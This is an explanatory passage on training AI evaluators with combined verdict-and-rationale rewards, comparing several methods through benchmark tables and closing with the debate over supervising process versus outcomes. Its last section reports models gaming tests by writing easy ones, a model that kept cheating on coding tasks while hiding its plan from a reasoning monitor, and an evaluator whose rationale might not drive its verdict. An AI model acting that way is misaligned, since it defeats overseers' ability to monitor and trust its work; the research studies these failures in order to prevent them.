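The Qwen team trained some evaluators with the product and rewarded others for verdicts alone. Both kinds matched the experts' verdicts about equally often during training, but those trained with the product scored higher on separate benchmarks. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons in reasoning and knowledge, their label accuracy was 79.1% versus 70.0% for a 14-billion-parameter model, and 82.0% versus 75.7% for a 30-billion-parameter one. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and to style, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points.

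The reasons also improved, but less outside the training data. On general prompts, the evaluator gave 25.1% of the experts' reasons before training and 37.2% after. On creative writing, the share rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%, so there the product mainly prevented the decline that verdict-only training caused.

The team then used both versions of the 30-billion-parameter evaluator to train a language model, and tested the results on Arena Hard v2.

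| Evaluator's reward | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before reinforcement learning) | 12.6 | 41.1 |
| Verdict only | 19.1 (17.5 to 20.9) | 62.0 (60.3 to 63.6) |
| Verdict × rationale | 21.2 (19.6 to 23.4) | 69.1 (67.5 to 71.0) |

The confidence intervals overlap on hard prompts but not on creative writing. They don't cover the variation between repeated training runs. An AI judge does the grading, so the seven-point gain could also partly reflect shared preferences. The gain is still one of the clearest results in favour of a combined reward.

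The corresponding results for R-Align are more mixed. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each evaluator, and the table gives the scores of the resulting models.

| Test | 8B evaluator: verdict only | 8B evaluator: R-Align | 14B evaluator: verdict only | 14B evaluator: R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 58.7 | 59.0 | 57.1 | 60.3 |
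| LiveCodeBench | 47.4 | 51.5 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 30.3 | 26.9 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| WildBench | 84.3 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 92.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| MultiChallenge | 55.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Average | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

R-Align won on six of the eight tests at each size. Training the evaluators on verdicts alone barely improved the models they were then used to train. With the untrained evaluators, those models already averaged 58.1 and 59.1.

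RM-NLHF's gain in label accuracy is smaller than its reported averages imply. Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8% over seven benchmarks for their 7-billion-parameter evaluator, against 61.6% without the bonus. But the seven scores behind the 64.8% average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2.

The downstream results for RM-NLHF are stronger. One copy of a model was trained with the RM-NLHF evaluator and another with a verdict-only evaluator, and four AI judges compared their answers. The RM-NLHF copy won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. All four judges preferred it, but its lead ranged from about 5 points with two of them to 23 with Gemini 3 Pro. Its answers were also shorter, so the judges weren't simply rewarding length.

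Wang and colleagues also tested the critiques as advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote answers using critiques from either RM-NLHF or the verdict-only evaluator, with instructions to change only what the critiques called for. With RM-NLHF's critiques, 87.2% of programs passed a standard coding test, compared with 82.3% with the verdict-only evaluator's critiques. The gain in mathematics was 1.4 points. The evaluator trained to give human-like reasons also gave somewhat more useful advice, even though its reward did not depend on revisions.

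### Why reasons alone were not enough

The Qwen team tried rewarding an evaluator only for its reasons, and found that its verdicts stopped following from its reasoning. It would list sound criticisms of one reply and then choose that reply, as critique E does with the coat problem.

A verdict can contradict its reasons when the reward depends on the rationale alone. Critique E then earns the same reward as critique A, so nothing in training favours the verdict that fits the reasons. Yet the model being trained receives only the verdict. Multiplying the rationale score by the verdict score restores the incentive to give a verdict that fits the reasons. The team mentions the failure in a short note without figures, so it is unknown how often the verdicts contradicted the reasons.

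Wang and colleagues found a milder problem when they gave the bonus for sound critiques even when the verdict was wrong. Average label accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and the quality of the critiques stopped improving late in training. Wrong verdicts almost never come with sound critiques, so a bonus in those cases probably goes mostly to critiques that the model comparing them has misjudged.

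### Stretching a small supply of human critiques

Wang and colleagues had human critiques for only 22% of their training pairs. For the rest, they used a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward a critique would have earned if a human critique had been available.

MetaRM is a copy of the evaluator with its text output replaced by a single number. It reads the prompt, both replies and the evaluator's critique, and learns from the pairs that do have human critiques. On the other pairs, its prediction $\hat{R}$ supplies the bonus:

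$$R = 1 + \max(0, \hat{R} - 1) \quad \text{if the verdict is right}$$

An evaluator that gives a correct verdict earns 1.3 if MetaRM predicts 1.3, but still earns 1 if MetaRM predicts 0.8. A wrong verdict earns 0 whatever MetaRM predicts, so MetaRM's mistakes can affect only the bonus above 1.

The evaluator's critiques change as it learns, so a MetaRM trained only at the start becomes less accurate at judging them. Wang and colleagues therefore update MetaRM at every step. They score the critiques that have a human reference, train MetaRM on those scores, and then use it to judge the rest.

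They tested this by hiding half of the human critiques in one collection. Using the bonus where critiques remained and verdicts alone elsewhere did worse than using verdicts alone on everything. They attribute this to conflicting signals, which makes sense, since a shallow reason that lost the bonus on one half received the full reward on the other. Using the continuously updated MetaRM worked about as well as having all the human critiques. A separate comparison used the same mixed scheme as its baseline. Replacing verdicts alone with the continuously updated MetaRM on the pairs without human critiques raised average label accuracy from 53.5% to 55.5% for one model and from 61.7% to 63.6% for another. A fixed MetaRM gave 54.9% and 62.7%.

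Relying on MetaRM's number without checking the verdict was risky. On the pairs without human critiques, this gave the first model its best average, 55.8%, but the second model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 dropped from 52.0% to 35.6%. The updating also lengthens each training step, by 26% for a 7-billion-parameter evaluator and 17% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

### Verdicts first, then revisions

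Xi and colleagues designed Critique-RL's first stage to prevent the overcautious and overeager critics that revision-only rewards had produced. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter actor answered 45.7% of questions correctly on its own, 53.9% with a critic trained with CTRL, and 58.4% with Critique-RL's critic. On AQuA, a multiple-choice test, it scored 65.0% with the CTRL critic and 65.8% with Critique-RL's.

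They also removed parts of the method, using a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training | MATH: correct after revision | AQuA: correct after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6% | 56.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 54.7% |
| Both stages, no verdict reward or drift penalty in the second | 47.3% | 53.5% |
| Both stages, with improvement on the draft replacing correctness of the revision | 48.2% | 53.9% |

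The last row helps show how noisy the scores are. Because each draft is fixed, rewarding the improvement should train much the same critic as rewarding the correct revision, yet the AQuA scores differ by 2.8 points. Skipping the first stage appeared to lower the AQuA score by the same amount, and it lowered the MATH score by one point. The results support rewarding verdicts and revisions together more clearly than they support doing so in two stages.

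### TAIScore against each signal alone

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of a combined reward with each of its parts. They trained one critic on whether the revision was better than the draft, another on a judge's rating of the critique, and a third on TAIScore, the combined reward. They then used each critic to help produce 6,000 pairs of drafts and improved revisions, and trained Qwen3-8B on those pairs. The table gives the trained model's scores on six measures, the first three from writing tests and the last three from research reports. The ± figures are standard deviations over three sets of answers.

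| Measure | No critic (starting model) | Untrained critic, 120 billion parameters | Revision only | Critique only | TAIScore | TAIScore, critic and actor trained in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 72.33 ± 0.08 | 75.41 ± 0.14 | 75.63 ± 0.09 | 75.18 ± 0.11 | 75.96 ± 0.12 | 76.72 ± 0.14 |
| HelloBench: open questions | 34.86 ± 1.95 | 36.01 ± 2.36 | 35.35 ± 2.68 | 35.51 ± 2.45 | 36.48 ± 2.56 | 39.84 ± 2.92 |
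| HelloBench: creative text | 39.14 ± 1.76 | 50.93 ± 2.18 | 45.14 ± 2.48 | 49.75 ± 4.32 | 53.78 ± 1.58 | 54.62 ± 1.92 |
| Key points covered, % | 71.93 ± 0.04 | 73.46 ± 0.09 | 74.37 ± 0.11 | 74.19 ± 0.13 | 75.21 ± 0.09 | 76.14 ± 0.13 |
| Key points contradicted, % | 1.15 ± 0.09 | 1.11 ± 0.08 | 1.12 ± 0.09 | 1.14 ± 0.11 | 1.09 ± 0.07 | 1.03 ± 0.05 |
| Report quality | 81.89 ± 0.07 | 82.51 ± 0.06 | 82.38 ± 0.07 | 82.32 ± 0.04 | 82.63 ± 0.06 | 83.15 ± 0.06 |

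TAIScore beat both single signals on all six measures. The revision reward beat the critique reward on four measures and lost to it on the two from HelloBench. Several of these gaps, including those for open questions and contradicted points, are too small to be meaningful. On creative text, the critique reward's lead of 4.6 points is about the size of its own standard deviation.

TAIScore's advantage is clearest on WritingBench, coverage of key points and report quality, where it is consistent but smaller than one point. Part of its lead over the revision reward may come from a finer scale. TAIScore has ten values, but the revision reward has only three, so four critiques of the same draft will often tie and give the critic no training signal. Kim and colleagues could test this by having the judge rate the revision alone from 1 to 10.

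People also preferred answers from the TAIScore-trained model to those from the model trained with the 120-billion-parameter critic, by 35 prompts to 7, with 7 ties. They did not compare it with models trained on the single signals. Updating the critic and the actor in turn over three rounds, which let the critic adjust its advice as the actor learned, improved results further with the same total number of training pairs.

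### When each check is usable

A combined reward requires checking both results and reasoning, but often only one can be checked. Results that arrive too late are of little use for training. The results of a 20-year pension plan, for example, will come in long after the AI that critiqued the plan is obsolete. But a reviewer can check today whether the plan assumes, as the critique alleges, that nobody lives past 85.

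Rare results cause a similar problem. Suppose one critic lets a dangerous error through in 2 of every 1,000 drafts and another in 1 of every 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from results alone, a developer would need about 23,500 drafts for each critic. The developer would need far fewer drafts if they planted known errors in some and checked whether each critic identified those errors. Some results, such as those of a letter of condolence, can't be measured at all or can be measured only by asking another AI evaluator.

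Results are the better check when reviewers can't follow the reasoning. An engineer who doesn't understand a critic's argument that two parts of a program can interfere with each other can still run the program and see whether the proposed change stops the crashes. If the engineer judged the argument instead, they might reward whichever critic sounded most confident. Some models in Wang and colleagues' test did poorly when they had no human critique to consult, which shows that AI reviewers have the same limitation.

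Evaluation is hardest when the results are unavailable and the reasoning is too difficult for people to check, as with a very capable system's advice on a one-time decision. One response is to break the reasoning into steps small enough for someone to check.

### The argument over supervising process

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit research organisation, argued for checking each step of an AI system's reasoning instead of training it only on final results. They said this can help with long-range forecasting, policy and basic research, where there are few results to train on. They also considered it safer, because a capable system trained on a measured result may learn to game the measure. As an example of relying on process, they noted that engineers had no earlier launches of the James Webb Space Telescope to learn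 from, but expected it to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that training on results alone produced about as many correct answers as training on reasoning steps, with less human labelling. But correct reasoning required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated that feedback. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used reward models to choose among many solutions to each math problem. The reward model trained on individual steps chose a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the one trained on final answers.

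The case for training on results became much stronger in 2025. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly with answer keys and software tests, and reported that reward models for individual steps had not been worth the effort. Steps are hard to define and to label correctly at scale, and the model in training can easily exploit the model that checks them. R1's success showed that a system can learn to reason well without anyone grading its reasoning, at least where answers are easy to check.

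The same year, OpenAI researchers found a different danger, that training on a model's reasoning can make the reasoning less useful as evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. When the pressure from this penalty was strong, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down the plan.

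Supporters of process supervision answer that it needn't penalise a model's private reasoning. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewarded each action according to whether an overseer thought it a good idea, without passing back any reward from later results. In one task, a model wrote tests and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, but their method did not. However, a model trained this way can't learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to see its value.

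DeepSeek returned to grading reasoning later in 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, because a written proof has no final answer to check. Wang and colleagues similarly consider results usually enough for grading mathematics, but not for grading a choice between two replies.

Much of this debate concerns the model that solves a problem, and the Qwen team stresses that rewarding a judge's reasons is a different task. But OpenAI's finding still applies to evaluators. R-Align, RM-NLHF and the Qwen team's product all require both a good verdict and good reasons, but none tests whether the reasons produced the verdict. An evaluator could therefore keep judging by length and learn to write whatever rationale the meta-judge accepts. To discourage this, developers could sometimes edit the feature that the rationale names and give the reward only if the verdict changes.
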